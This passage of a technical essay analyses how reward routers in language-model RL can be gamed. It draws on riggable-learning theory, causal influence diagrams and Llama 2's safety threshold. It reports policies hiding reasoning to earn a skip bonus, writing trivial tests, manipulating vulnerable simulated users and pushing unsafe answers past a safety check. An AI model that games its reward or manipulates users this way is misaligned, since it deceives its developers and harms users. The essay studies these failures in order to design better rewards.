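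Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, gave each response 1 if its answer was correct and 0 if not, and added a constant $\delta$ when the response skipped the reasoning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with several values of $\delta$ and tested it on MATH500, a set of school competition problems, and on the 30 much harder problems of AIME 2024:

| $\delta$ | MATH500, share skipping reasoning (%) | AIME, share skipping reasoning (%) | AIME accuracy (%) |
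|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 0.2 | 34.8 |
| 0.01 | 67.0 | 19.8 | 32.5 |
| 0.02 | 62.6 | 21.3 | 31.3 |
| 0.05 | 76.8 | 40.4 | 31.0 |
| 0.075 | 84.2 | 64.2 | 29.2 |
| 0.1 | 90.4 | 83.5 | 26.7 |

A bonus one-tenth the size of the reward for a correct answer moved the policy from almost always reasoning on AIME to almost always skipping the reasoning, and accuracy fell by eight points. The policy receives the bonus for skipping whether or not its answer is right, so training favors skipping even though it causes some extra errors.

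These runs show the direction of the effect but can't test the exponential formula, because Zhang and colleagues used no KL penalty and forced half of the training responses into each branch. Without a penalty, the policy should in theory always skip the reasoning on problems where $\delta$ exceeds the accuracy lost by skipping it, and never skip it on problems where $\delta$ is smaller than that loss. The gradual rise in the table is consistent with this if the accuracy loss varies from problem to problem, though a short training run would also make the rise more gradual.

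Steering was the aim here, and a moderate bonus worked. At $\delta = 0.05$, average accuracy over three test sets was 2.4 points above the original model's, and responses were 53% shorter. Rewarding a change of branch is a problem only when the reward doesn't match what the developer values. But choosing the right reward takes care even with one checker and one explicit constant. *When2Think* (2026) tested a separate bonus for skipping the reasoning and found little benefit, while larger values tended to lower accuracy. Its final recipe uses one bonus coefficient for correct answers in both modes, with a further rule that adjusts the bonus for responses that reason. With two separately trained reward models, a developer has to find a suitable offset even though the recipe doesn't state either model's constant.

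### The same incentive in a single update

The formula describes the optimum of training. Real runs stop well before that, but the incentive is already present in the first update. Suppose source $A$ gives a good answer 0.8 and a poor one 0.6, while source $B$ gives a good answer 0.5 and a poor one 0.3. Both sources correctly rank the good answer higher, and by the same margin. The policy writes four responses to one prompt, and each source scores one good response and one poor one. The average reward is 0.55.

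| Response | Reward | Reward minus baseline, mixed group | Reward minus baseline, group from one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, branch $A$ | 0.8 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Poor, branch $A$ | 0.6 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| Good, branch $B$ | 0.5 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Poor, branch $B$ | 0.3 | −0.25 | −0.10 |

With either source alone, training makes good answers more likely and poor answers less likely. In the mixed group, training makes the poor answer in $A$ more likely and the good answer in $B$ less likely.

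Each figure in the mixed column is the sum of ±0.10 for quality and ±0.15 for the branch. When the two have opposite signs, the branch part determines the sign of the total because it is larger. In an evenly split group like this one, the branch part is larger whenever the gap between the sources exceeds the gap between good and poor answers.

The answers that training reinforces change as the policy shifts toward branch $A$. Let $p$ be the share of responses in $A$, and suppose half the answers in each branch are good. The baseline is then $0.4 + 0.3p$. The good answer in $B$ falls below the baseline once $p$ passes one third, while the poor answer in $A$ stays above it until $p$ reaches two thirds. When nearly every response is in $A$, training separates good from poor answers again, almost as it would with a single reward source. The damage is then harder to see in the rewards, because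 the policy is improving within a branch that training favored only for its higher average reward.

Something similar can happen with a single reward model. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a paper on training very large models, describes "advantage flipping", in which the uneven reward curves of Bradley–Terry models make responses near the group's average hard to compare. In the table, the two responses nearest the average also get the wrong sign. With two sources, though, responses further from the average can get the wrong sign as well. If $A$'s scores were another 0.4 higher, the poor answer in $A$ would get +0.25 and the good answer in $B$ would get −0.25.

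### Does the policy have to know about the router?

A natural objection is that the policy seems unable to steer the choice of reward source, because it receives only the prompt and has no access to the router or training code.

The policy's sampled responses vary in tone, length and form, and some happen to be routed to the branch that gives higher rewards. On average, those responses receive rewards above the baseline, so the update makes them and other responses with similar features more likely. The next group then contains more of them. The policy doesn't need to represent the router's rule, because a tendency that correlates with the rule earns the same reward.

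*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) traces a shift of this sort to individual updates. Its reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, with no bonus for any branch, yet training moved the model towards responses that resemble extended reasoning. In groups of five, GRPO rewards a correct answer most when the other four are wrong, and these lone correct answers resembled extended reasoning more than correct answers from groups with several did. Wrong answers that received smaller penalties also resembled it more. A single gradient step on such responses moved the model measurably towards the reasoning style. If a correlation this indirect can shift the policy, a reward source that scores one branch higher on every prompt should shift it easily. A shift between styles during training is therefore not, on its own, evidence of a fault in a router.

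The policy can shift entirely to one mode. In *AdaThinking-E* (2026), a model that could answer with or without reasoning soon stopped reasoning altogether during training, even on complex questions. The paper discusses this in terms of a length-related bias, so a badly set bonus may not be the cause. Its remedy is to train the token that selects the mode with a separate signal from the rest of the response.

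Sometimes the policy learns to pass the router's test without learning the behaviour the test was meant to detect. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines models trained with extra reward for skipping the reasoning. The reward rule checks whether a response opens with the marker that ends the reasoning section. Some responses opened with that marker and received the extra reward, but then reasoned at length anyway. In the first-stage model of AutoThink, an earlier system, AIME 2024 responses that counted as skipping the reasoning averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for the others.

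Under the scheme that Gan and colleagues adapt from AutoThink, a correct answer gets a reward of 2 in the no-reasoning branch and 1 in the reasoning branch, while a wrong answer gets −1 and 0 respectively. Suppose the policy can reason in either branch and is right with probability $q$ in both. Its expected reward is $3q - 1$ in the no-reasoning branch and $q$ in the reasoning branch, so it gets more reward by reasoning in the no-reasoning branch on every problem that it solves more than half the time.

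In response, Gan and colleagues set a length limit for each prompt at twice the average length of the final solutions in the responses that do reason. Any response in the short branch that exceeds the limit gets −2. This kept the rate of disguised reasoning below 10% on all their test sets. Zhang and colleagues had seen less of the problem in AdaptThink. In their 7-billion-parameter model, 4.2% of supposedly direct answers showed signs of reasoning, up from 0.9% before training, and the smaller model showed no increase. Both groups looked for such signs in models of similar size, so the details of the reward and the length limits seem to matter a good deal.

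The objection is right that the policy has to write a response in the branch before training can reinforce it. AdaptThink's starting model almost never skipped its reasoning, so ordinary GRPO had nothing to reinforce, and the model kept reasoning at length throughout training. It learned the other branch only with forced sampling. A policy that could infer the router's rule from its prompt might find a rare branch sooner than it would through random variation. But if the reference model already enters a branch one time in ten, as in the example above, a group of 16 responses misses it less than a fifth of the time.

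### Would it help to block gradients through the router?

Engineers often stop one part of a system from influencing another during training by blocking the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each parameter. Blocking the gradient from the reward through the router to the policy may therefore seem to prevent the policy from learning to influence the router.

In standard training there is no such gradient to block. Text consists of discrete tokens, and as Rafailov and colleagues note, this makes the objective impossible to differentiate directly. Zhang and colleagues say the same of the test on the first token in AdaptThink. Policy-gradient methods, the family to which GRPO belongs, avoid the difficulty by differentiating the probability of each response and leaving its reward alone:

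$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big] = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters. The first step holds because $R$ is a fixed function of the prompt and response, and the second rewrites the sum as an average over sampled responses. $R$ enters the update only as a number that weights each response, so the update would be the same whether the router were a neural network, a list of keywords or a person, as long as the values of $R$ were the same.

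The incentive survives in those numbers. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy writes in branch $A$, and let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the average rewards in the two branches. Ignoring the KL penalty, the expected reward is $p\,m_A + (1-p)\,m_B$. If the responses within each branch stay as they are, increasing $p$ raises it at a rate of

$$m_A - m_B.$$

In the four-response example, the rate is 0.3. To remove it, a developer would have to change the rewards or the way training compares them.

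Related work on retrained reward models suggests that leaving out part of the gradient can even make exploitation worse. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) consider training in rounds, where developers update the reward model on the policy's latest responses, so those responses influence the policy's future rewards. The full gradient of the objective has two terms: the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed, and a "parameter-steering" term for the policy's effect on the reward model's next version. Standard training drops the second term. The policy still exploits the reward model's blind spots, and retraining on the resulting responses reinforces the errors.

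Gauthier and colleagues' remedy restores an approximation of the missing term. In their theory, a policy that accounts for the next round of retraining avoids responses that the reward model currently overrates. Adding the correction prevented the collapse in small simulations and in training with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The remedy doesn't carry over directly to routing, because it deals with influence on a reward model's future parameters, whereas a router selects among sources that may never change. But in their experiments, as in routing, the policy needed only the reward numbers to exploit a fault. Stuart Armstrong and others have studied the wider problem of agents that can influence how their reward is chosen, under the name "riggable learning processes".

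## When is the choice of reward outside the policy's control?

The choice of reward is outside the policy's control when nothing the policy writes can change which reward source applies. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) gives two mathematical conditions for this. It studies an agent that has to learn its reward function while acting to maximise it. The agent's actions and observations form a history $h$, and a learning process gives each candidate reward function $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h)$. This learning process is similar to a router that picks a reward source after reading a prompt and a response.

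The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, which means that the reward function depends only on the environment $\mu$:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

The history matters here only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. The agent's actions can reveal the reward function but can't change it.

The weaker condition is that the process is unriggable. For every policy $\pi$, the expected reward function

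$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h)\, R$$

must be the same, and this must also hold from any point partway through the history. The sum is a weighted mixture of the candidate functions, so the condition is that no policy can shift the weights on average. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be open to influence.

### A child asks a parent about a career

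In the paper's main example, a child who will become a banker or a doctor asks one parent which to choose, and the answer determines the child's reward function. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the banker function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives 1. Whether the child can manipulate the process depends on what the parents would say.

Suppose the parents always agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely. The process is then uninfluenceable, because the parents' shared opinion is a fact about the world and asking either of them only reveals it.

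Now suppose that each parent's answer is an independent coin flip. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of "banker" is one half, so the expected reward function is always an equal mixture of the banker and doctor reward functions, and the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because in the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the reward function depends on which parent the child asks.

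Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The expected reward function is the banker function if the child asks the mother and the doctor function if the child asks the father. The process is riggable, and the child does best by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues remark that this is hardly learning at all, since the child chooses the career by choosing which parent to ask.

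A chess example shows why being unriggable isn't enough. A coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. With or without the swap, the agent is rewarded for a white win half the time, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent is rewarded whenever its opponent wins, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

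### Accepting less on every candidate function

A riggable process can also lead an agent to accept less reward under every candidate function. Armstrong and colleagues return to the child who knows that the parents disagree, and charge a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career follows. The child still asks her. The household-chemicals example has the same structure, as the table shows:

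| Choice | First reward function | Second reward function | Reward actually received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 (banker) | 0 (doctor) | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 (banker) | 1 (doctor) | 1 |
| Vague answer | 0.3 (helpfulness) | 0.8 (safety) | 0.8 |
| Full answer | 0.6 (helpfulness) | 0.9 (safety) | 0.6 |

Asking the father is better under both career functions, and the full answer is better under both reward sources. In each case, the agent makes the worse choice because that choice also selects the reward function that gives a higher reward.

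An agent that maximises reward under an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a near-converse, that every riggable process leads to such a sacrifice under some relabelling of its reward functions, meaning a substitution that preserves mixtures of them. If a riggable router chooses between two reward models, then for some pair of replacement models the optimal policy would write answers that both replacements rate lower. A router that has not caused this problem with one pair of reward models may therefore cause it with another.

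### What the conditions imply for routers

In single-turn training, prompt-only routing fixes the reward source before the policy writes anything. The policy cannot influence the choice as long as the router and the sources stay the same during training.

Under response-dependent routing with two sources, let $p$ be the probability that the policy's response to a prompt lands in branch $A$. The expected reward function for that prompt is

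$$p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B.$$

This changes with $p$ unless the two sources agree on the score of every response to the prompt. The router is therefore riggable whenever the policy can change $p$ and the sources differ, even if only by a constant. This condition establishes only that the choice can shift. The branch-odds formula gives the size of the shift.

The chess problem doesn't arise in single-turn training. Suppose a hidden coin flip chooses between a routing rule and its reverse, which sends every response to the other source. Any response then has an equal chance of going to either source, so its expected reward is the average of the two scores. The policy can still influence which source it gets in a particular case, but it can't observe the coin flip and has no later move in which to use the result. In multi-turn training, it may have a later move.

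### Does "rigging" describe what the policy does?

The composite reward is still one fixed function, and a policy that maximises it is doing what the training rewards. Armstrong and colleagues also combine their candidate reward functions into one, and they note that nobody can tell from the combined function whether the process behind it was riggable.

The same reward can be written with or without a router. Suppose a grader marks short answers out of 1 and long answers out of 0.5. A developer could describe this as one grader, or as two reward sources with a router that chooses between them by length. Training would be identical, and few people would call it rigging if the policy learned to write short answers.

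*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that alter their own reward function. Judging whether an agent has tampered requires knowing which part of the environment the designers regard as the reward function and what conditions they expected to hold, in addition to the ordinary description of states, actions and rewards.

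A router should choose the reward that the developer thinks is right for the prompt. If the developer thinks every answer to a question about chemicals should be judged on safety, the router should choose the safety reward whatever the answer says. A policy that changes the router's choice by changing the tone of its answers is rigging in Armstrong and colleagues' sense.

Another developer might want to send dangerous answers to a safety source and harmless ones to a helpfulness source. No single source is then right for the prompt, and the developer intends the policy to shift away from dangerous answers. The offsets between the sources may still be badly set, but that is an ordinary mistake in reward design.

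BayesianRouter fits neither description well, because all its reward models are meant to measure human preference. If a policy moved towards responses that the chosen model overrates, "reward hacking" would be the better term.

If every source scores one response above another and the composite reward ranks them the other way, that is a warning sign even when the developer's intention is unclear. Such a composite reward is hard to defend unless the developer distrusts all the sources.

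### A graphical test for the incentive

A causal influence diagram shows whether a design leaves room for this kind of influence. It is a graph with nodes for the agent's decision, its utility (here, the reward) and other variables, with arrows from causes to effects. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses these graphs to define an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive over a variable if the decision's effect on that variable, considered separately from its other effects, changes the agent's expected utility.

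They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to the utility. The two routing designs differ in one arrow:

- Prompt-only routing has the paths prompt → source → reward and prompt → response → reward. No path leads from the response to the source.
- Response-dependent routing adds an arrow from the response to the source, which creates the path response → source → reward.

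A missing path is more informative than a path that is present. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) notes that without a path from a decision to an outcome, the agent can't change that outcome, intentionally or not. When there is a path, the test shows only that some reward functions and probabilities would create an incentive. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't compare the strength of different incentives. If two reward sources always gave the same scores, the path would still exist, but the policy would gain nothing from using it.

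Their example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. It can get more clicks by changing the user's opinions, because the posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks. To fix this, the designers could instead reward the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions would bring no extra reward.

### Conversations

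Prompt-only routing no longer keeps the choice of reward outside the policy's control when the policy helps write the prompt. In a conversation, the second prompt includes the policy's first reply and the user's reaction to it. A router that uses only the conversation so far is prompt-only at each turn, but its choices after the first turn depend on the policy's earlier replies.

Suppose a user asks about household chemicals and then sends a follow-up. The router sends questions about precautions to the safety source and questions about chemistry to the helpfulness source. In the earlier example, the safety source's scores averaged 0.85 and the helpfulness source's averaged 0.45. If the follow-up answers earn similar averages, a first reply that leads the user to ask about precautions adds 0.4 to the conversation's total reward, compared with one that leads the user to ask about chemistry.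 This difference between prompts would cancel out in single-turn training, but it doesn't here because the first reply helps determine the second prompt.

In current training set-ups such as *MIMESIS* (2026), a language model plays the user and writes each new message from a history that includes the agent's replies. The user simulator stays frozen, and GRPO compares groups of complete conversations. *MIMESIS* studies user simulation rather than reward routing. But if a developer added a router that read each new user message, it could choose different reward sources for conversations in the same group, even though they began with the same task.

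A policy can learn to exploit a simulated user's reactions. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compares two simulators that differ in temperature, which controls how varied the replies are. The agent trained with the more predictable simulator earned higher rewards, but its performance with a different model as the user got worse. The agent trained with the more varied simulator earned less during training but eventually did better with the unfamiliar user.

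A policy can also exploit its reward selectively. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models on simulated user feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating other users properly. If a policy steered later prompts only in a small share of conversations, average routing rates might barely change.

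When the prompt determines the reward, developers can keep that choice outside the policy's control by training on one reply at a time, with conversations recorded before training began. The policy then can't change the earlier turns, which are part of the prompt.

### Agents that change what they observe

An agent that writes files or runs programs changes its own later inputs. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step coding task in which those inputs affect the reward. The model first writes test cases for a problem and receives a reward if they are valid and correct, whether or not they cover the problem well. It then writes code, and its reward depends partly on whether the code passes those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward rose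 over training, but its code did badly on high-quality held-out tests.

In the second step, the tests are already part of the input, so the scoring rule is fixed before the model writes any code. A diagram of that step alone would show no control incentive over the tests, since the incentive arises in the first step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent a control incentive over all later states and rewards.

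Their remedy, also called MONA, trains each step only on its own reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later. The model then earns no extra reward in the first step for making the second one easy, as long as the overseer's estimate doesn't depend on what actually happens afterwards. Applied to conversations, MONA would stop rewarding early replies for steering later routing. It wouldn't help when a router reads the same reply that is scored, because MONA can't prevent reward hacking within a single step. It may also stop the model from learning good strategies whose value the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for today's systems.

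Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested agents in text versions of small grid games. The games give the agent a visible reward and separately keep a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In a tomato-watering game, GPT-5-mini earned 13.26 in visible reward and 3.41 on the hidden score, a gap consistent with exploiting what it could observe. One of the four models, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, showed no gap. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on several of the games. Training raised the visible reward but did not improve the hidden score, and sometimes lowered it. None of these games has a router, but a router that relied on an agent's observations would have a similar weakness if the agent could alter them.

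### Prompts that the model writes

In self-play training, a proposer writes problems and a solver tries to answer them. *CompassPlay* (2026) notes that both may share the same weights. In *Search Self-play* (2025), they are a single policy with two system prompts. When they do share weights, a router that reads only the problem is reading text the policy wrote.

The proposer's reward usually depends on difficulty. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) describes a natural choice,

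$$1 - 2\,|\nu - 0.5|,$$

where $\nu$ is the solver's success rate. The score is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. According to *Skill Self-Play*, proposers trained on this score alone often write ill-posed or unsolvable tasks to create artificial difficulty. Its remedy is to give the proposer a reward only for tasks that pass a quality check.

Routing would give the proposer another way to create artificial difficulty. If one reward source marked answers almost at random, the solver would succeed about half the time on every problem sent there, and the proposer would get nearly the full reward. The problems could be well posed, so a check on their structure wouldn't catch this. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) already checks answers to some kinds of problem by majority vote among the solver's answers and to others with test cases, so a proposer that could choose the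 kind of problem would also choose how the answers are checked.

Developers can keep the choice of reward outside the policy's control by fixing the type of problem and its checker before the model starts writing problems. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) has a model write its own programming problems and scores its solutions with a formal verifier, a program that checks mathematically whether code meets its specification. The model has little influence over the verdict on its code, but the method works only where such verification is possible.

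### Routers that learn from the policy

A router that takes only prompts as input can still depend on the policy's responses if it keeps learning during training. LASER's router uses the policy's own representation of each prompt, so as the policy changes, that representation can change and the same prompt can go to a different reward model.

LASER also learns from the policy's training loss. For reasoning tasks, Nguyen and colleagues add to the DPO loss a second term that is low when the policy gives the preferred response a high probability per token. This term can give more credit to a reward model that prefers what the policy already tends to write.

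The policy can therefore influence LASER's choice of reward model, but training doesn't directly reward it for doing so. Each DPO update fits the current labels, and the loss doesn't depend on which reward model the router chooses later. The likely result is a feedback loop between the policy's response patterns and the router's choices. A method that trained the policy on its total reward over many router updates would give it an incentive to influence the router.

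Freezing the router stops this loop, which is one advantage of the fixed first-stage router that Wu and Lu compare with their full system. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists ARCO, a method for multi-step agents that instead lets the scoring criteria and rewards evolve with the policy. Developers can also recreate the loop by hand if they adjust a router after looking at the policy's outputs. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable.

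### Routing on a frozen model's response

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable: use the reward function that the process would have produced under some fixed default policy. For example, suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can rig this by writing the reward function itself. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, tampering with the real envelope doesn't change the agent's reward function.

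This was tested in a small grid world based on the career example, where each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Under the default policy, the agent walks to the mother, so her answer counts as the correct one.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
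| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent wastes steps asking a question whose answer it already knows. In the second, it avoids asking, because either parent would say "doctor" and it does better by staying uncertain and taking the banker's money. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer.

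For a router, the natural default policy is the frozen reference model. The developer samples a response $y_0$ from that model, lets the router read it, and uses the chosen source to score the policy's own response $y$:

$$R_{\mathrm{cf}}(x,y) = r_{k(x,y_0)}(x,y), \qquad y_0 \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x).$$

No path leads from $y$ to the choice of source. If the reference model's responses land in branch $A$ with probability $q$, the expected reward is

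$$q\,r_A(x,y) + (1-q)\,r_B(x,y).$$

This is a prompt-only mixture, as in ArmoRM, except that the weights depend on the reference model's behaviour. Suppose the reference model gives a mainly informative answer to the household-chemicals question 70% of the time. The full answer then gets an expected reward of 0.69 and the vague one 0.45. The full answer would score higher for any value of $q$, because both sources give it a higher reward. Every response in a GRPO group should share the same $y_0$, since otherwise offsets between the sources would add noise to the comparison. The developer can sample the frozen responses and choose the sources before training begins, so the extra computation is modest.

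The drawback is that the router's choice doesn't depend on the policy's current response. Suppose the router sends dangerous answers to a safety source and harmless ones to a helpfulness source, and the reference model almost always answers the chemicals question harmlessly. If the policy starts writing directions for making toxic gas, the router will still use the reference model's harmless answer and choose the helpfulness source. The router also can't match the reward source to the current response, which BayesianRouter and uncertainty-based routing try to do.

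*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that counterfactual agents may ignore a user's genuine correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the default policy. A router has the same problem when training produces a kind of response that the reference model never wrote. Updating the reference model periodically would help, but the policy's behavior in one period would then affect the routing in the next.

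There may be no way to avoid all of these drawbacks. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways to define an AI system's objective when the system can influence people's preferences. Each either can fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Routing is a narrower problem because a developer can fix the prompts, the router and the sources in advance. However, the router then can't respond to what the policy has learned to write.

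## Which switching rules pay the policy to cross a boundary?

A router that reads the response draws a boundary through the possible answers to a prompt, and two answers that differ by a few words can fall on opposite sides of it. The boundary jump is the change in reward when a small edit moves an answer across. If the edit hardly affects either source's score, the jump from branch $A$ to branch $B$ is close to

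$$J = r_B(x,y) - r_A(x,y).$$

Whether a switching rule rewards the policy for crossing a boundary depends on the gap between the two sources' rewards there, regardless of whether the edit improved the answer. A large gap can be intentional, since a developer may want the policy to leave one of the branches. It does harm when it favours the worse answer, or when the check that sets the boundary misjudges a bad answer and puts it in the higher-reward branch.

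### Llama 2's rule

Meta's rule for its Llama 2 chat models, which it released in 2023, has both problems. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because a single model can struggle to do well on both. It tagged the prompts that might draw out unsafe answers. During reinforcement learning it combined the safety score $s$ and the helpfulness score $h$, each between 0 and 1, like this:

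$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ has a safety tag or } s(x,y) < 0.15,\\ h(x,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

On tagged prompts the safety model scores every answer, so there is no boundary. On untagged prompts the threshold is meant to catch dangerous answers to questions that looked harmless, but it also creates a boundary with a jump of about $h - 0.15$.

| Answer to an untagged prompt | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
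|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, just below the threshold | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Helpful, just above it | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Unhelpful, just below the threshold | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Unhelpful, just above it | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A tiny gain in safety multiplies the helpful answer's reward by five, which pushes the policy in the direction Meta wanted. But the less safe version of the unhelpful answer gets the higher reward. Similarly, a plain refusal might score 0.95 for safety and 0.05 for helpfulness, so on an untagged prompt it gets a reward of 0.05, less than an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 would get.

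The rule can even give a higher reward to an answer that both reward models score lower. An answer that scores 0.14 for safety and 0.04 for helpfulness receives a reward of 0.14, while one that scores 0.16 and 0.05 receives 0.05. Meta chose the threshold to separate safe responses from unsafe ones, but that doesn't make a safety score of 0.15 comparable with a helpfulness score of 0.15.

Above the threshold, the reward depends only on helpfulness, so equally helpful answers with safety scores of 0.16 and 0.95 receive the same reward. Suppose that for some prompt, helpfulness falls as safety rises, with $h = 0.9 - 0.5s$. The reward is then highest at $s = 0.15$, where it is 0.825. Training would push the policy to the boundary, where a small error by the safety model is enough for an unsafe answer to be scored as safe.

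Before training, Meta applied the logit function, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, to the chosen score and standardised the results. This keeps the order of the answers but stretches the low end of the scale. The helpful answer's step from 0.14 to 0.70 becomes 2.66 units, and the unhelpful answer's advantage for being less safe, 0.14 against 0.05, becomes 1.13. The unwanted gap grows from about a sixth of the wanted one to more than two fifths. The KL coefficient was 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones, too weak to stop the policy from exploiting a gap of this size at the optimum. Stopping after 200 to 400 updates probably restrained the policy more than the penalty did.

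On Meta's safety test set, the threshold flagged only 55% of the unsafe responses (its recall), and 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe (its precision). The other 45% of unsafe responses passed, and on an untagged prompt each would have received its full helpfulness score.

The opposite mistake, flagging a safe response, looks rarer, though Meta gives no figure for it. In Meta's safety data, 18% of pairs had one safe and one unsafe response, 47% had two safe ones and 35% had two unsafe ones, so about 44% of responses were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the threshold would flag about 5% of safe responses. On untagged prompts, however, almost every answer is safe. If one answer in a hundred were unsafe, more than nine in ten flagged answers would be safe, and the helpful ones among them would lose most of their reward. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Meta's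 safety prompts were adversarial and safe answers to everyday questions should be easier to recognise.

These incentives all follow from the formula. Meta doesn't report seeing the policy act on any of them, or comparing this rule with another. It checked its rewards against a more general reward model trained on public data and saw no divergence. It also kept retraining its reward models on comparisons between recent versions of the policy, which should have corrected some of the errors the policy was learning to exploit.

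### What a missed answer is worth

The effect of missed dangerous answers depends on their reward and on how strongly training optimizes for reward. Suppose 10% of the reference model's answers to a prompt are dangerous. A dangerous answer gets a reward of 0 if the check catches it and 0.8 if the check misses it, because the helpfulness source scores detailed instructions highly. A good answer gets 0.6. Under the optimal policy, the odds of a missed answer against a good one are multiplied by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. The table shows the share of dangerous answers after training.

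| Recall of the check | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.04$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 8.6% | 27% | 88% |
| 95% | 6.1% | 4.0% | 45% |
| 99% | 5.8% | 0.8% | 14% |

With Meta's recall and $\beta = 0.1$, the check catches most dangerous answers at the start, but training still nearly triples the share of answers that are dangerous. At $\beta = 0.04$, training makes the policy more dangerous even when the check catches 99% of dangerous answers.

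A harsher penalty for the answers that the check catches would do almost nothing, because at $\beta = 0.1$ those answers have already disappeared. Better recall would help, as would a smaller reward gap between missed answers and good ones. If missed and good answers both earned 0.6, dangerous answers would fall to about 5% at a recall of 55%, and a weaker KL penalty would not raise that share again. The example also assumes that recall stays fixed, which is optimistic because a policy may learn to write answers that the check misses more often.

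### Four other ways to combine two scores

Developers have several alternatives to Llama 2's rule. With scores between 0 and 1 and a threshold $t$, they are:

- the minimum, $\min(s,h)$;
- the product, $s \times h$;
- a veto with a floor, which gives $h$ if $s \ge t$ and 0 otherwise;
- a conditional bonus, which gives $s$, plus $h$ if $s \ge t$.

Here are the switching rules with $t = 0.5$, applied to five answers to the question about household chemicals. The fifth answer gives the same directions for making toxic gas as the fourth but words them as a safety lesson, and the safety source wrongly rates it as safe.

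| Answer | $h$ | $s$ | Llama 2's rule, untagged | Minimum | Product | Veto | Conditional bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Vague answer | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Refusal | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Gas recipe, caught | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Gas recipe, missed | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.55 |

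The missed recipe comes first in every column. No way of combining the scores can repair a safety score that is wrong.

The rules differ in the rows above it. The caught recipe still earns more than a refusal under Llama 2's rule, the minimum and the product, but less under the veto and the conditional bonus. When both sources score one answer above another, Llama 2's rule can still reverse that order, but none of the four alternatives can.

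**The minimum** is a genuine switching rule, because it sends each answer to whichever source scores it lower. But changing branch never pays on its own. Suppose answer $y$ goes to the safety source and earns $s(y)$, and another answer $y'$ earns more. Then

$$s(y') \ \ge\ \min\big(s(y'),h(y')\big) \ >\ s(y),$$

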